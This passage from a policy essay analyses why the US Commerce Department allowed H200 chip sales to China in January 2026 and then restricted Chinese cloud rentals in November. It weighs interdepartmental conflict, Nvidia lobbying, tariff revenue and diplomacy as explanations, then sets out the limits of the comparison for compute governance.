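BIS made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026 and restricted Chinese rentals in November. Trump was president both times, with Howard Lutnick as Commerce Secretary and Jeffrey Kessler as head of BIS. The period between the two rules is therefore the best opportunity to separate a change of aims from other explanations.

The two decisions could both follow from wanting China to get American computing power only with American permission, and BIS's stated aims in both years are compatible with that. In January BIS let Chinese companies apply for a chip below the best American level, with testing and customer checks. In November it closed a route, rental, by which they could use the best chips without applying. But the same broad aim would also have allowed BIS to reject the H200 or leave rentals alone, so it doesn't explain why officials chose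 these measures or why the second took ten months longer.

**Disagreement between departments.** The most visible difference is who wrote the rules. BIS publicly attributed the November text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Former Commerce official Christopher Padilla called this unprecedented and saw a possible breakdown in coordination, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which cited the South China Morning Post.

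Participants' accounts support the explanation. *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that "Commerce has the pen" and said his deputy had pressed for months for action against Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. Trump then told reporters that one view was to avoid insulting China and the other was to get "down and dirty", and that he could not call either right or wrong. *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (Horsley, 2026) describes a struggle between Commerce, whose job is to promote sales abroad, and departments that wanted a harder line.

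Caution is warranted because Bessent was defending his own department during a scandal and has not been consistently tough. In July 2025 he described the H20 restriction as something to trade away, and a few days after the November rule he saw no need for more limits on older chips. The Treasury may also have won the argument over the rule's text without gaining control of its results. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, notes that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

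Companies influenced some decisions. Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS dropped it. Huang met Trump a week before officials promised to allow H20 sales again. The Associated Press relays a New York Times report that Lutnick, who was reportedly close to Huang, had resisted stricter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China.

But Nvidia lost two of these contests. Officials restricted the H20 in April 2025, at a cost the company put at $15 billion, and BIS issued the November rule despite Nvidia's objections. Huang had resigned only days before BIS released the rule. That timing is consistent with the idea that tighter controls became possible once Nvidia's influence fell, but equally consistent with officials wanting to respond to an embarrassing scandal. A person familiar with BIS's investigation of Megaspeed told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened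 in it, but this anonymous denial concerns only the investigation and leaves open whether Nvidia influenced the rule.

Tariff revenue could explain more than lobbying does. The United States charges a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the country on their way to China, but not on chips that Tencent rents in a Malaysian data centre. A government that wanted the money would therefore have reason to allow the sales and restrict the rentals. However, the sums were small, at most about $600 million in the best quarter, and BIS gave security as its reason for restricting rentals. There is no direct evidence that revenue influenced the November decision.

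The evidence that bargaining with China drove the changes is strongest for July 2025, when the US again allowed H20 sales to China during a truce over rare earths and Bessent said the restriction had been a negotiating chip. According to UA.News, Trump has since suggested that Lutnick delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid escalation, which makes diplomacy a plausible reason for the delay.

Bargaining with China explains November's restriction on rentals less well. BIS imposed it just before Trump met Xi, which could have been an attempt to gain leverage or a sign that officials had stopped worrying about Beijing's reaction. The explanation would be more convincing if it had ruled out one of these possibilities in advance. If Washington relaxes the rule in exchange for Chinese concessions, that would be good evidence that it was seeking leverage. Bargaining with China also does little to explain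 why Washington dropped Poland's cap.

BIS called the AI Diffusion Rule burdensome, which is believable given how much reporting it required. But the replacement is 132 pages long and may require an exporter to learn about its customer's customer. If the burden had been the main objection, BIS would probably have written a simpler rule.

Practical experience explains the tightening better than official aims do. National Law Review criticizes BIS for discarding a working rule before it had a replacement. That is slightly unfair, because on the day BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, it also issued a policy statement on training models for customers from arms-embargoed countries. But the statement covered only weapons and military-intelligence uses, so Chinese companies kept renting chips in Southeast Asia for ordinary commercial work. The November 2026 rule was partly a fix for this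 gap, but officials had known about the rentals since at least January 2025, when BIS warned about them. Experience therefore does not explain why they waited so long to act.

The change of aims in May 2025 explains well why the tiers and caps ended. After that, official aims set broad limits on what the administration would do, but struggles between departments and events such as the scandal seem to have mattered more for what it did and when. Bargaining with China best explains the H20's return. For the H200, the available accounts do not show whether the motive was diplomacy, revenue or a sincere belief that sales would keep China dependent, and Trump may well have had all three in mind.

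### Limits of the comparison

These cases all come from the United States, and no comparable country kept the AI Diffusion Rule when the United States gave it up. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody can measure whether its caps would have reduced smuggling or led Brazil to buy from Huawei. The cases are therefore much better evidence of which designs officials were willing to keep than of which would have worked.

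The framings also overlap. China's military use of American chips could be described as misuse or as a shift in the balance of power, and the same licence requirement would suit both descriptions. Classifying such cases differently would change how well the controls appear to serve those two framings. It would make little difference for accidents, because the stated dangers did not include loss of human control.

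Official reasons are also imperfect evidence of motives. Even Bessent's frank remark about the H20 may have been partly meant to make a retreat look planned. Memoirs and internal records could change the explanation for several of these decisions, especially the H200 decision.

The law limits how far the comparison applies to compute governance in general. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, so the agency could not have used it to order safety tests for a model that an American company trained and kept at home. The lack of such tests therefore reflects the choice of export controls, and a domestic licensing system for large training runs might have a very different record. But BIS had wide freedom over the conditions it attached to exports. It asked foreign data centres how they vetted their staff and whether their server halls had windows, and it could have asked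 their customers for safety test results.
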